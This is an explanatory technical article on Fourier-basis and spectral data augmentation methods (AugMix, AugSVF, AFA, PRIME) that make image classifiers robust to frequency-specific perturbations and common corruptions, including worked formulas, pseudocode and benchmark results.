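# Fourier-basis and spectral data augmentation as a defence against frequency-specific fragility in image classifiers

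## Why image classifiers fail at particular spatial frequencies, and how this is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a grid of pixel values and returns a label, such as "frog" or "ambulance". Classifiers reach high accuracy on clean photographs, yet many fail when the image also contains a faint, regular pattern of stripes that hardly affects a human viewer. How often they fail depends on how fine the stripes are. Two families of training methods aim to repair this weakness. Fourier-basis augmentation adds random wave patterns to the training images, while spectral augmentation randomly strengthens or weakens the waves that already make up each image.

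### Images as sums of waves

Spatial frequency is the number of times a brightness pattern repeats across an image. The slow fade of an evening sky has a low spatial frequency, while fur and gravel have high ones. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of sinusoidal waves, each with a single frequency and direction. For one colour channel $X$ of $N$ by $N$ pixels, it assigns to every pair of whole numbers $(k,l)$ the complex number

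$$F(k,l)=\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}X(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i(km+ln)/N}$$

Here $k$ counts the cycles down the image and $l$ the cycles across it. The magnitude of $F(k,l)$ is the amplitude, or strength, of that wave, and the angle of $F(k,l)$ is the phase, or where the crests lie. The inverse transform rebuilds the image exactly. The finest wave the grid can hold has $N/2$ cycles, with light and dark on alternate pixels.

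People recognise an image mostly from its Fourier phase. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, combined the phases of a bird photograph with the amplitudes of a snake photograph, and the result looks like a noisy bird. Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, did a similar swap inside the hidden layers of several trained classifiers and found that the prediction mostly followed the image that supplied the phase. However, the small networks that Ricci and colleagues trained on textures first learned to separate the classes by amplitude and only later used phase. A training method that rescales amplitudes can therefore change an image considerably, including cues that networks pick up early, and still leave its subject recognisable.

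Natural images hold most of their energy at low frequencies. Amplitude falls roughly as $1/f$ with frequency $f$, so a wave with 20 cycles typically has a tenth of the amplitude and a hundredth of the energy of a wave with two cycles. The high frequencies are weak but still informative. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested classifiers on heavily filtered versions of ImageNet. Accuracy still exceeded 30% when only the lowest frequencies were left and the pictures were blobs of colour. With only high frequencies, it reached 50%, even though the pictures were nearly invisible to people. There is no reason to expect a network that uses such detail to be robust when the detail is disturbed.

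### How large is a wave?

A Fourier basis wave is an image made of one sinusoid. Experimenters usually fix its size by its $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, whereas work on attacks often states the largest change to any pixel. Converting between the two takes one step. A wave $A\cos(2\pi(km+ln)/N+\varphi)$ has squared values that average $A^2/2$ over the grid. Its $N^2$ pixels therefore add up to $A^2N^2/2$, and its norm is $AN/\sqrt{2}$. If the norm is $v$, the peak change is

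$$A=\frac{v\sqrt{2}}{N}$$

On a 32 by 32 image, norm 2 gives a peak of 0.088 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 22/255, and norm 4 gives about 45/255. On a 224 by 224 image, the usual ImageNet input size, norm 15.7 gives 25/255 and norm 24 gives 39/255. The formula fails in a few cases, such as the constant image and the one-pixel checkerboard, where every pixel changes by $v/N$. In colour images, these norms apply to each channel separately.

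### The single Fourier attack

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, showed how badly one such wave can disrupt a classifier. Their single Fourier attack adds the same wave to every image and clips the result to the valid brightness range. The attacker chooses only the frequency, by adding each candidate wave to a batch of images, counting how many predicted labels change, and keeping the wave that changes the most. The attacker needs no access to the model's weights, output scores or training data, and searches over only two whole numbers, whereas earlier methods adjusted tens of thousands of pixel values.

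On ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato tested a single wave on four architectures. With a peak change of 10/255, the wave altered about 40% of predictions (35% to 50%, depending on the network), compared with 8% to 12% for random noise within the same limit. At 20/255, it altered about 70% (62% to 76%), compared with 15% to 20% for random noise. These percentages are fool ratios, the share of predictions that changed whether or not they were originally right, so they are not quite error rates. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, the best wave for each network changed 51% to 82% of predictions at 10/255, compared with 5% to 8% for random noise.

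Tsuzuku and Sato also changed single pixels by up to the full brightness range, but this almost never fooled the networks, so concentrating a change is not enough by itself. The comparison with waves is fair on CIFAR-10, because a 10/255 wave has norm 0.89 per channel and a fully changed pixel has norm 1 at most. They then repeated the wave test on multilayer perceptrons, which have no convolution, and in most cases found no comparably sensitive frequencies. Some convolutional networks also lacked the weakness. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, waves changed fewer than 1% of the predictions in three of the four convolutional networks.

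### Fourier heat maps

An attacker looks for the one worst wave, but a defender wants to know about all of them. Yin and colleagues built a map for this purpose. They take a wave $U_{i,j}$ of norm 1 at frequency $(i,j)$ and form the perturbed image $X+rvU_{i,j}$, where $v$ is the chosen norm and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, independently for each colour channel. They record the model's error rate over many test images and colour the cell $(i,j)$ accordingly. Repeating this for every cell produces the Fourier heat map, with the lowest frequencies in the centre and finer waves further out. (Tsuzuku and Sato draw similar maps the other way round, with the highest frequencies in the centre.)

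For normally trained models, the map shows high sensitivity to all but the lowest frequencies, both on CIFAR-10 at norm 4 and on ImageNet at norm 15.7. Some of the norm-15.7 waves cut ImageNet accuracy from 76% to below 30%, and some waves of norm 24 cut it below 10%, although a person could still tell what the pictures showed. Training with noise or adversarial examples changes the map considerably.

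The published ImageNet map covers only the central 63 by 63 cells, so it stops at 31 cycles along each axis, although a 224-pixel image can hold 112. "All but the lowest" therefore does not include the finest detail. Tsuzuku and Sato tested the full range on ImageNet and found the greatest sensitivity at the middle frequencies and relative robustness at the highest. The method's fixed norm also affects the results, because it gives every wave the same energy, while most of the image's own energy is at the centre of the map. A wave at two cycles is added to strong image content at that frequency, but an equally strong wave at twelve cycles may overwhelm the content there. This imbalance probably explains some of the robustness at the centre.

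*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) still uses heat maps, for CIFAR-10 networks with most of their weights deleted, and reduces each map to one number, the average percentage rise in error over the intact network. Newer kinds of model also have frequency weaknesses, but the pattern varies. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) found that CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, is sensitive well into the middle and high frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures, and found that random noise changed about half of the answers whether it was confined to low frequencies, confined to high frequencies or spread over all of them.

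### Ordinary damage and worst-case damage

Few real photographs are distorted by a pure sine wave, so researchers also test defences on common corruptions, such as noise, blur, snow, fog, contrast changes and JPEG compression. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for small images. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure performance on corruptions absent from training.

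Corruption accuracy is the unweighted average of accuracy over all corruption types and severities. The normally trained CIFAR-10 model of Yin and colleagues scored 96% on clean images and 77% on corrupted ones, with accuracy ranging from 54% under impulse noise to 95% under brightness changes. Fog and contrast changes act mainly on low frequencies, while noise is spread evenly over the spectrum and so is strong, relative to a natural image, at high frequencies. A training method can therefore improve accuracy on one group and reduce it on the other while barely changing the average.

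Mean corruption error (mCE) adjusts for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. If $E_{k,s}(f)$ is the error of model $f$ under corruption $k$ at severity $s$, and $f_0$ is a baseline model, then

$$\mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{s}E_{k,s}(f)}{\sum_{s}E_{k,s}(f_0)}$$

usually multiplied by 100, so that the baseline scores 100 and lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich took AlexNet, a network from 2012, as the baseline. Yin and colleagues took their own normally trained model, so a score from one paper means little beside a score from the other. The mCE can also disagree with corruption accuracy. In the CIFAR-10-C results of Yin and colleagues, an adversarially trained model had the better average accuracy, 81% against 77%, and the worse mCE, 108 against 100. Division by the baseline's error is the reason: under brightness changes the error rose from 5%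 to 13%, a small loss in accuracy but a ratio above 2.5.

Adversarial training prepares a model for the worst case. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, give the usual definition, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)$$

For each training image, adversarial training searches for the perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$ that most raises the loss, then adjusts the model to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The search takes a lot of computation, and someone has to choose $\varepsilon$ beforehand. Accuracy on clean images also tends to fall. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yin and colleagues, it fell from 96% to 87%. Frequency augmentation draws its perturbations at random, so it doesn't need the search, which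 is much of its appeal.

### Where the weakness may come from

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image. If the input is a pure wave, the output is a wave of the same frequency, but shifted and stronger or weaker. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that when such layers are stacked without nonlinear steps between them, and the image wraps around at its edges, the inputs that the stack amplifies most are single Fourier waves. This explains why waves disturb these networks efficiently. It does not explain which frequencies a given network will depend on, because that is affected by training.

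A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and training reaches some of these solutions more readily than others, a preference called implicit bias. Much of the work on frequency fragility rests on the claim that convolution and gradient training together favour solutions that rely on a few frequencies, often high ones, so that a disturbance at those frequencies disrupts the prediction. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, proved a version of the claim that networks come to rely on few frequencies, but only for linear networks. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, argue that the bias towards high frequencies comes from the small filters of practical networks, since a filter confined to a few pixels cannot also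 be confined to a narrow band of frequencies.

Ortega Caro and colleagues tested the idea on nonlinear networks by adding a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, in both the training and test sets. The pattern contained a sparse set of frequencies that depended on the image's class. Adding it raised the test accuracy of a nonlinear fully connected network from 48.5% to 59.6%. A nonlinear network with small convolutional filters went from 56.7% to 98.8%, so it had learned to rely on the added frequencies. In a separate comparison, networks with equally small filters but different weights at each position emphasised high frequencies much less, which suggests that the emphasis comes from weight sharing and not from filter size alone. It also depends on the data, since it did not appear on MNIST, whose images contain little useful fine detail.

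The bias is unlikely to account for all adversarial fragility, so removing it would probably leave other weaknesses. Ortega Caro and colleagues found that vision transformers, which process images in patches and use little convolution, had lower-frequency adversarial perturbations but were still vulnerable. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that convolutional networks with random weights already have adversarial perturbations close to the smallest size possible, before training could have introduced a frequency preference.

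Training on frequency perturbations might make a network rely less on a few frequencies, in which case it should also improve accuracy on waves and corruptions that were absent from training. Or it might leave that reliance in place and only make the network robust to the perturbations it was trained on. Good accuracy on the kinds of wave used in training could result from either.

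## Training with added sinusoidal noise

The most direct defence against a Fourier attack is to add Fourier basis waves to the training images and leave the labels unchanged. Training on ordinary corruptions in this way can fail to generalise. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier experiments in which networks trained on some blurs failed on blurs with other settings, and its remedy is to vary the training images so much that there is little to memorise. Both of the main methods for training with waves follow that advice by drawing each wave at random, but they differ greatly in the strength of the waves and the number of images that contain them.

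### AugMix

AugMix is a general augmentation procedure that randomly mixes nine ordinary image edits and does not itself add sinusoidal noise. Five of the edits are spatial (rotation, and shearing and shifting along each axis), and four change tones, such as posterising, which reduces the number of brightness levels. Hendrycks and colleagues left out noise, blur, brightness changes and other edits that overlap with ImageNet-C.

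For each training image, AugMix makes three copies and applies a chain of one, two or three randomly chosen edits to each. It then averages the three results, because longer chains would add variety but soon make the images unrecognizable. It draws the weights of the average from a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, so every way of dividing a total weight of 1 among the three results is equally likely. Finally, it blends the average with the original image in a proportion drawn from a Beta(1,1) distribution, which is uniform between 0 and 1.

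AugMix runs this procedure twice per image and so gets two different mixed copies. If the model's predicted class probabilities are $p_0$ for the original and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the copies, the loss is

$$L(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2),\qquad \mathrm{JS}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\frac{p_0+p_1+p_2}{3}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three predictions are from their average $M$, with $\mathrm{KL}(p\|M)=\sum_j p_j\ln(p_j/M_j)$. Suppose there are two classes and the model gives the first class probability 0.9 on the original, 0.7 on one copy and 0.2 on the other. The average is 0.6, the three KL terms are 0.23, 0.02 and 0.33, and the divergence is their mean, 0.19. The divergence is zero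 when all three predictions agree and cannot exceed $\ln 3$, about 1.10. Only the prediction on the original image is compared with the label, so the copies push the model towards consistency and affect its correctness only indirectly.

### AugSVF: the wave as a tenth edit

Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, added a Fourier basis wave to AugMix's list of edits and changed little else. They call the method AugSVF, for spatial, vision and Fourier.

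```
wave(z):
    choose a frequency and direction    # weighted, see below
    phase ~ uniform {0, 1/3, 2/3 of a cycle}
    v     ~ uniform [1, 2]
    return clip(z + wave of norm v per channel, 0, 1)

mix(x):
    (w1, w2, w3) ~ Dirichlet(1, 1, 1)
    m ~ Beta(1, 1)
    for i = 1, 2, 3:
        d ~ uniform {1, 2, 3}
        z_i = x after d random edits from
              {5 spatial, 4 tonal, wave}
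    return (1 - m) * x + m * (w1*z_1 + w2*z_2 + w3*z_3)

training step for image x with label y:
    a = mix(x);  b = mix(x)
    loss = cross_entropy(p(x), y) + λ * JS(p(x); p(a); p(b))
```

For example, the first chain might shear and rotate a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image, the second equalise its tones, and the third rotate it and then add a wave of norm 1.5, which has a peak of about 17/255. If the chain weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and $m$ is 0.6, the wave reaches the network multiplied by $0.6\times0.3$, so its norm is 0.27 and its peak is 3/255.

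This dilution is typical. The average of $m$ is 1/2, the average chain weight is 1/3 and the average norm before mixing is 1.5, so a wave in the mixed image has an average norm of 0.25, unless a later edit in the chain changes it. The same distributions imply that only about 2% of waves keep a norm above 1. With ten equally likely edits, only about 46% of mixed copies contain any wave. Soklaski and colleagues tested their models against waves of norm 1 to 4 at a phase held out of training, so nearly all the test waves were stronger than nearly all the training waves. The training waves had the same frequencies as the test waves, but robustness in that test can't come from training on the same strengths.

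### Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation

Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, put the waves at the centre of the method. Their Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (AFA) makes a wave-carrying copy of every training image, with a different wave in each colour channel. The wave is

$$A_{f,\omega}(u,v)=R\,\sin\!\big(2\pi f\,(u\cos\omega+v\sin\omega-\pi/4)\big)$$

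where $f$ is the frequency, $\omega$ the direction, and $R$ a constant that gives the wave norm 1. AFA does not draw the phase separately. In this formula $f$ multiplies the constant $\pi/4$, so the phase follows from the frequency.

```
training step for image x (M by M pixels) with label y:
    x_main = x, with other visual augmentation if desired
    for each colour channel c:
        f ~ uniform [1, M]
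        ω ~ uniform [0, π]
        σ ~ exponential with a chosen mean
        x_aux[c] = clip(x[c] + σ * A(f, ω), 0, 1)
    p_main = model(x_main, main normalisation)
    p_aux  = model(x_aux, auxiliary normalisation)
    loss = 1/2 * [cross_entropy(p_main, y)
                  + cross_entropy(p_aux, y)]
```

Drawing wave strength from an exponential distribution makes weak waves common and stronger ones increasingly rare, though any strength is possible. The released software, nis-research's *Auxiliary Fourier Augmentation*, uses a mean strength of 10 in its example settings for ImageNet. At that mean, half of the waves have a norm below 6.9, and about a fifth exceed 15.7, the norm used for Yin and colleagues' ImageNet heat map.

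Consider one pixel of a 224 by 224 image, in column 6 and row 23, with red, green and blue values of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.30. Suppose that AFA draws these waves:

| Channel | Cycles $f$ | Runs | Strength σ | Peak change | Change at this pixel | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | across | 20 | 0.126 | +0.126 | 1.00 (clipped from 1.076) |
| Green | 5 | down | 6 | 0.038 | −0.020 | 0.48 |
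| Blue | 200 | across | 4 | 0.025 | +0.025 | 0.325 |

The network now classifies both copies. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on the ordinary copy and 0.4 on the copy with the waves, the two cross-entropies are 0.22 and 0.92, and the loss is their average, 0.57, most of which comes from the copy with the waves. Unlike AugMix, which only trains the model to treat an altered copy like the original, AFA trains it to classify that copy correctly. Vaish and colleagues also tried the Jensen-Shannon loss with AFA, but it brought no significant gain in robustness and did slightly worse on CIFAR-100, so they kept the simpler average.

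The mean strength seems to matter little. Vaish and colleagues varied it up to about 14 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and found that means of 10 or more gave the best robustness, with no clear trend in clean accuracy. This is surprising on CIFAR-10, because a wave of norm 10 on a 32×32-pixel image has a peak of 0.44, almost half the brightness range. It is about forty times as strong as the average wave that reaches the network in AugSVF.

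Vaish and colleagues prove that each AFA wave changes the image's Fourier transform at a single frequency, but their proof applies to a continuous, unbounded wave. On a pixel grid, the result is exact only if the wave completes a whole number of cycles along both axes. AFA draws $f$ and $\omega$ from continuous ranges, so most of its waves also change neighbouring frequencies, and clipping introduces further frequency components. This is probably harmless or even useful for training, since it exposes the network to slightly more than pure waves.

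### A second set of normalisation statistics

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers. During training, such a layer takes each internal feature, subtracts its mean over the current batch of images, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. It also keeps running averages of the means and standard deviations, which it uses at test time.

Strong waves in some of the training images can distort the statistics that normalisation layers use. For example, a feature that responds to fine stripes might have an average value of 1 on ordinary photographs and 3 on photographs with waves. If one layer handles equal numbers of both, its running mean settles near 2, which fits neither. At test time the layer would subtract about 2 instead of 1 from this feature on ordinary photographs, and later layers would receive values unlike those they had learned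 from. AFA therefore gives each normalisation layer a main branch for ordinary images and an auxiliary branch for images with waves, each with its own statistics, scale and shift. The branches share all the convolutional filters.

There is some direct evidence that the two kinds of image need different treatment. In a ResNet-50, Vaish and colleagues found that the learned scales and shifts of the two branches differed most in the early layers and became more alike deeper in the network. One would expect this if the early layers responded to the stripes and later layers extracted similar features from both copies.

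These ResNet-18 results come from an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see what it contributes. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by corruption accuracy, in per cent.

| Training set | Standard training | AFA without auxiliary parts | AFA with auxiliary parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2 / 73.7 | 92.4 / 83.3 | 94.7 / 88.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.3 / 48.3 | 72.3 / 58.7 | 77.9 / 62.5 |
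| Tiny ImageNet | 61.6 / 23.9 | 59.0 / 28.9 | 62.5 / 33.4 |
| ImageNet | 68.9 / 32.9 | 66.7 / 33.3 | 68.2 / 35.9 |

On CIFAR-100, adding waves without the auxiliary parts lowered clean accuracy by six points. With them, clean accuracy fell by less than half a point, and corruption accuracy was almost four points higher. The pattern is similar on the other datasets, although the apparent rise in clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is doubtful. Vaish and colleagues elsewhere report 63.6% for standard training on that dataset, and compared with that figure, clean accuracy would have fallen by one point.

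The ablation does not show how much of this is due to the second branch. In the runs without auxiliary parts, images with added waves replaced the ordinary ones and the loss had a single term, so the network lost its wave-free copies along with the second branch. The full method also used a different ResNet variant. A network trained on both copies with one set of statistics would separate these causes, but the ablation has no such run.

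The transformers that Vaish and colleagues trained have no batch normalisation and so need no second branch, but they were still trained on both copies of each image. On CIFAR-100, AFA changed the clean accuracy of three transformer designs by −0.9, +0.9 and +1.4 points. Keeping ordinary copies in the loss may therefore be enough to protect clean accuracy in such networks. It is less clear whether it would be enough in a ResNet, where batch normalisation would blend the statistics of the two copies.

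At test time the network uses only the main branch, so even a noisy or striped image is normalised with statistics gathered entirely from images without AFA's waves. If the network had dealt with the waves only by adjusting the auxiliary branch's scales and shifts, those adjustments would not help at test time. The gains in corruption accuracy must therefore come through the parts of the network that process images both with and without the waves, chiefly the filters. Vaish and colleagues also found that AFA made the filters' weights smaller in a ResNet-50, whereas AugMix alone did not. Neither finding shows which frequencies the filters now use, but together they make it unlikely that AFA only teaches the network to handle striped images separately.

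### Which frequencies the methods draw

A 32 by 32 image has 513 distinct waves besides the constant one. Most are high-frequency, because the number of waves near a given frequency grows roughly in proportion to that frequency. Only 24 of them, about 5%, have four cycles or fewer. Soklaski and colleagues point out that picking waves uniformly from the grid therefore favours high frequencies.

They therefore weight the draw so that each distinct frequency is equally likely, however many waves share it. How much this helps the low frequencies depends on what counts as distinct. The grid contains 134 different values of $\sqrt{k^2+l^2}$, and nine of them are at four cycles or below, so giving every value an equal chance raises the low frequencies' share to only about 7%. Grouping the values by nearest whole cycle would raise it to about 17%. The group's software library, described in rAI-toolbox's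 *Augmentations*, includes a function that generates every distinct wave on a grid once, which is the unweighted set.

AFA draws each wave's frequency uniformly and its direction separately, so a region of the frequency grid near two cycles receives about six times as many draws as an equally large region near twelve. On a 32-pixel image, about 10% of the draws have four cycles or fewer, twice the share under uniform sampling from the grid. Normally trained networks are least sensitive to waves at these low frequencies, but fog and contrast changes also act there, so the extra draws could help with corruptions that high-frequency noise would miss.

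AFA draws frequencies up to $M$, the full image width, although the finest wave an $M$-pixel grid can hold has $M/2$ cycles. If $u$ and $v$ in the published formula run from 0 to 1 across the image, the faster waves fold back to lower frequencies. At the pixels, a wave with $M-q$ cycles along one axis is identical to a wave with $q$ cycles, apart from its phase. The blue wave in the example above, nominally at 200 cycles, therefore has $224-200=24$ cycles. The horizontal and vertical parts of a slanted wave fold separately, and the result often still has a high frequency. Folding changes AFA's overall coverage little. On a 32-pixel image, it raises the share of waves with at most four cycles only from about 10% to 11%. However, the actual frequency of a training wave can be quite different from its nominal one.

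Two student theses at the University of Twente, where AFA also originated, tried to choose the frequencies more deliberately. Fattahi Mehr (2022), in *Data Augmentation using Fourier-Basis Noise*, trained models on predefined sets of frequencies and found that high-frequency waves significantly improved robustness to common corruptions. Part of that gain may be due to the benchmarks, which include several kinds of noise that are strong at high frequencies. Zeng (2023), in *Learning data augmentation policies for computer vision using additive Fourier-basis noise*, used reinforcement learning to search for useful combinations of waves. The combinations it found also outperformed the baseline, and adding other kinds of augmentation improved the results further.

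### AFA in medical imaging

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is a natural setting for testing AFA because the scanner records the Fourier transform of the image, called k-space, and a computer reconstructs the picture from it. Vaish, Meister and colleagues used AFA to train networks that outline parts of the heart and the prostate (*Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations*, 2025). They built on nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation system that already applies eight standard augmentations, and compared AFA with MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels.

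Their version of AFA picks one coordinate of the image's Fourier transform at random, adds a positive number drawn from an exponential distribution, and transforms back. If every coordinate is equally likely, this favours high frequencies more than the original AFA does. Because the added number is real and positive, the resulting wave always has a crest at the corner where the pixel coordinates begin. As in the original method, training combines altered and unaltered images.

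The first test applied 14 kinds of distortion, such as ghosting, motion and noise, at five severities. None appeared in training in that form. The score is the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines and equals 1 for a perfect match. Adding AFA to the standard augmentations raised the score from 0.801 to 0.850 on distorted heart scans and from 0.730 to 0.760 on distorted prostate scans. MixUp alone reached 0.842 and 0.758, and combining it with AFA gave the highest scores, 0.862 and 0.770. On undistorted scans, AFA changed the score little, from 0.925 to 0.920 for the heart and from 0.825 to 0.826 for the prostate.

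One of the 14 distortions, spike noise, is very similar to AFA itself. It occurs when a brief radio-frequency disturbance corrupts a point in k-space, which produces a sinusoidal stripe pattern in the image. Improvement on spike noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar damage. But Vaish and colleagues found that combining AFA with MixUp improved robustness to all the distortions, so this similarity can't fully explain the gains.

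The second test used real scans from other sources, with different patients, scanners and settings. AFA helped less here. A network trained on heart scans from one French hospital had a Dice score of 0.870 on scans from several other centres, compared with 0.874 with AFA and 0.880 with MixUp. On an outside prostate dataset, the scores were 0.705 with neither method, 0.718 with AFA and 0.737 with MixUp, while the best model trained on that dataset reached 0.826. Adding AFA to MixUp did not improve the Dice score further on the heart scans and slightly lowered it on the prostate scans.

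## Training with altered image spectra

Spectral augmentation rescales an image's own waves or replaces their amplitudes with those of another image, whereas AugSVF and AFA add waves unrelated to the image. The results often look more distorted than an image with an added wave. But most of the change is at low frequencies, where natural images have most of their energy, so the training may not prepare a network for strong waves at higher frequencies.

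### PRIME

Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, built an augmentation from three random changes to an image: a filter, a warp and a colour mapping. The name is short for "primitives of maximum entropy". The entropy of a probability distribution measures how spread out it is, and the maximum-entropy principle is to state a few constraints and then choose the most spread-out distribution that satisfies them:

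$$\max_{\mu}\; H(\mu)=-\int \log\mu(f)\,d\mu(f)\quad\text{subject to the constraints}$$

Here $\mu$ is a distribution over image changes $f$. The constraints set the average strength $\sigma^2$ and smoothness level $K$ of these changes, and fix the boundary values of the warp and the colour mapping. A narrower distribution would give some distortions more weight for no stated reason, and nobody has a complete list of the corruptions that a classifier's inputs will contain.

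The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the $K$ by $K$ pixels around it:

$$\omega(x)=x*(\delta+w)$$

The asterisk stands for convolution, $\delta$ is the filter that returns the image unchanged, and $w$ is a grid of $K^2$ random weights. Modas and colleagues fix the expected sum of the squared weights at $K^2\sigma^2$. The maximum-entropy density under that constraint is proportional to $\exp(-\sum w_{ab}^2/2\sigma^2)$. This density is a product of one factor per weight, so the weights are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$.

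The warp moves each point $r=(r_1,r_2)$ of the image by a smoothly varying displacement $\tau'(r)$:

$$\tau(x)(r)=x\big(r+\tau'(r)\big),\qquad \tau'(r)=\sum_{i^2+j^2\le K^2}\beta_{ij}\,\sin(\pi i r_1)\sin(\pi j r_2)$$

The coefficients $\beta_{ij}$ are normal with variance $\sigma^2/(i^2+j^2)$, so finer ripples tend to be smaller. The coordinates run from 0 to 1, and the sines are zero at both ends, so the image's borders stay in place. Modas and colleagues took this construction from Petrini and colleagues, along with limits on $\sigma$ that stop the image from folding over itself.

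The colour mapping changes each pixel according to its own value in each channel:

$$\gamma(x)(r)=x(r)+\sum_{n=0}^{K}\beta_n\odot\sin\big(\pi n\,x(r)\big)$$

Each $\beta_n$ holds three normal coefficients of variance $\sigma^2$, one per channel, and $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel. Values of 0 and 1 stay fixed. Here the variance does not shrink as $n$ grows, because Modas and colleagues found that shrinking it made the changes almost imperceptible. For ImageNet they set $K$ to 500 but used only 20 consecutive values of $n$ at a time to save memory.

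Random pixel noise would fit the same scheme, since independent normal noise is the maximum-entropy additive change. Modas and colleagues left it out because most corruption benchmarks do not allow additive perturbations in training. They did this for fair testing, so the omission is not evidence of whether additive noise would help.

PRIME combines the three changes in much the same way as AugMix combines its edits:

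```
prime(x):
    z_0 = x
    for i = 1, 2, 3:
        z_i = x
        repeat 3 times:
            g ~ uniform {no change, filter, warp, colour}
            σ ~ uniform [σ_min, σ_max]    # range depends on g
            z_i = g(z_i) with strength σ
    (a0, a1, a2, a3) ~ Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1)
    return a0*z_0 + a1*z_1 + a2*z_2 + a3*z_3
```

PRIME gives the original image an average weight of 1/4 in the result, compared with 1/2 in AugMix. With nine draws from four options, about 92% of augmented images contain at least one random filter, twice the share of AugSVF's mixed copies that contain a wave. Modas and colleagues also used AugMix's Jensen-Shannon loss on the smaller datasets, but dropped it for full ImageNet to save computation. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, training took 1.27 times as long with PRIME as standard training did, and 1.20 times as long with AugMix.

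### Filtered waves and added waves

Convolving an image with a filter multiplies its Fourier coefficients by those of the filter. This is exact if the image wraps around at its edges. A random filter with entry variance $s^2$ therefore turns the coefficient $F(k,l)$ into $F(k,l)\,(1+W(k,l))$, where

$$W(k,l)=\sum_{a,b}w_{ab}\,e^{-2\pi i(ka+lb)/N}$$

The change is $F\,W$. Because the weights are independent and have mean 0, the cross terms in $|W|^2$ vanish on average, and each of the $K^2$ squared terms contributes $s^2$:

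$$\mathbb{E}\,|F(k,l)\,W(k,l)|^2=K^2s^2\,|F(k,l)|^2$$

The factor $K^2s^2$ is the same at every frequency, so the expected change is larger at frequencies where the image has more energy. The filter can't create a wave at a frequency the image lacks. An added wave of norm $v$ has energy $v^2$ whatever the image contains.

The difference is considerable on real images. Mao and Li (2026), in *Flicker-DDPM*, averaged the energy spectrum over all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and found that energy falls as $f^{-2.70}$, somewhat faster than the usual $1/f^2$ rule. A wave with 12 cycles therefore has about $6^{2.7}\approx126$ times less energy than a wave with two cycles, and about 11 times less amplitude. Suppose that an image's two-cycle wave has norm 1, and that the filter is 3 by 3 with $s=0.1$:

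| Norm at each frequency | 2 cycles | 12 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| The image's own wave | 1 | 0.089 |
| Typical change made by the filter | 0.30 | 0.027 |
| Change made by an added wave of norm 1 | 1 | 1 |

The filter changes each wave by about 30% of its strength. At 12 cycles, this change peaks at 0.3/255, which is less than one brightness level. The added wave peaks at 11/255, 11 times the strength of the image's original wave at that frequency.

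PRIME's filters can be much stronger than this. Modas and colleagues set the maximum $\sigma$ at 4 for a 3 by 3 filter. At that maximum, the formula gives a typical change of 12 times the image's own wave, with a norm of 12 at two cycles and about 1.1 at 12 cycles. Mixing reduces both figures, but a strong filter can evidently approach the strength of a norm-1 wave at 12 cycles. When it does, it typically changes the coarse waves 11 times as much. The picture stays recognisable because each new pixel combines nine neighbouring ones, so edges stay roughly where they were.

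The strength of a given setting also depends on the software. Albumentations' *StochasticConvolution*, a library version of the filter, divides the random weights by $K$ so that the expected energy of the change does not grow with the size of the filter. According to its documentation, PRIME's own code pads the image with zeros, so the formula is only approximate near the borders.

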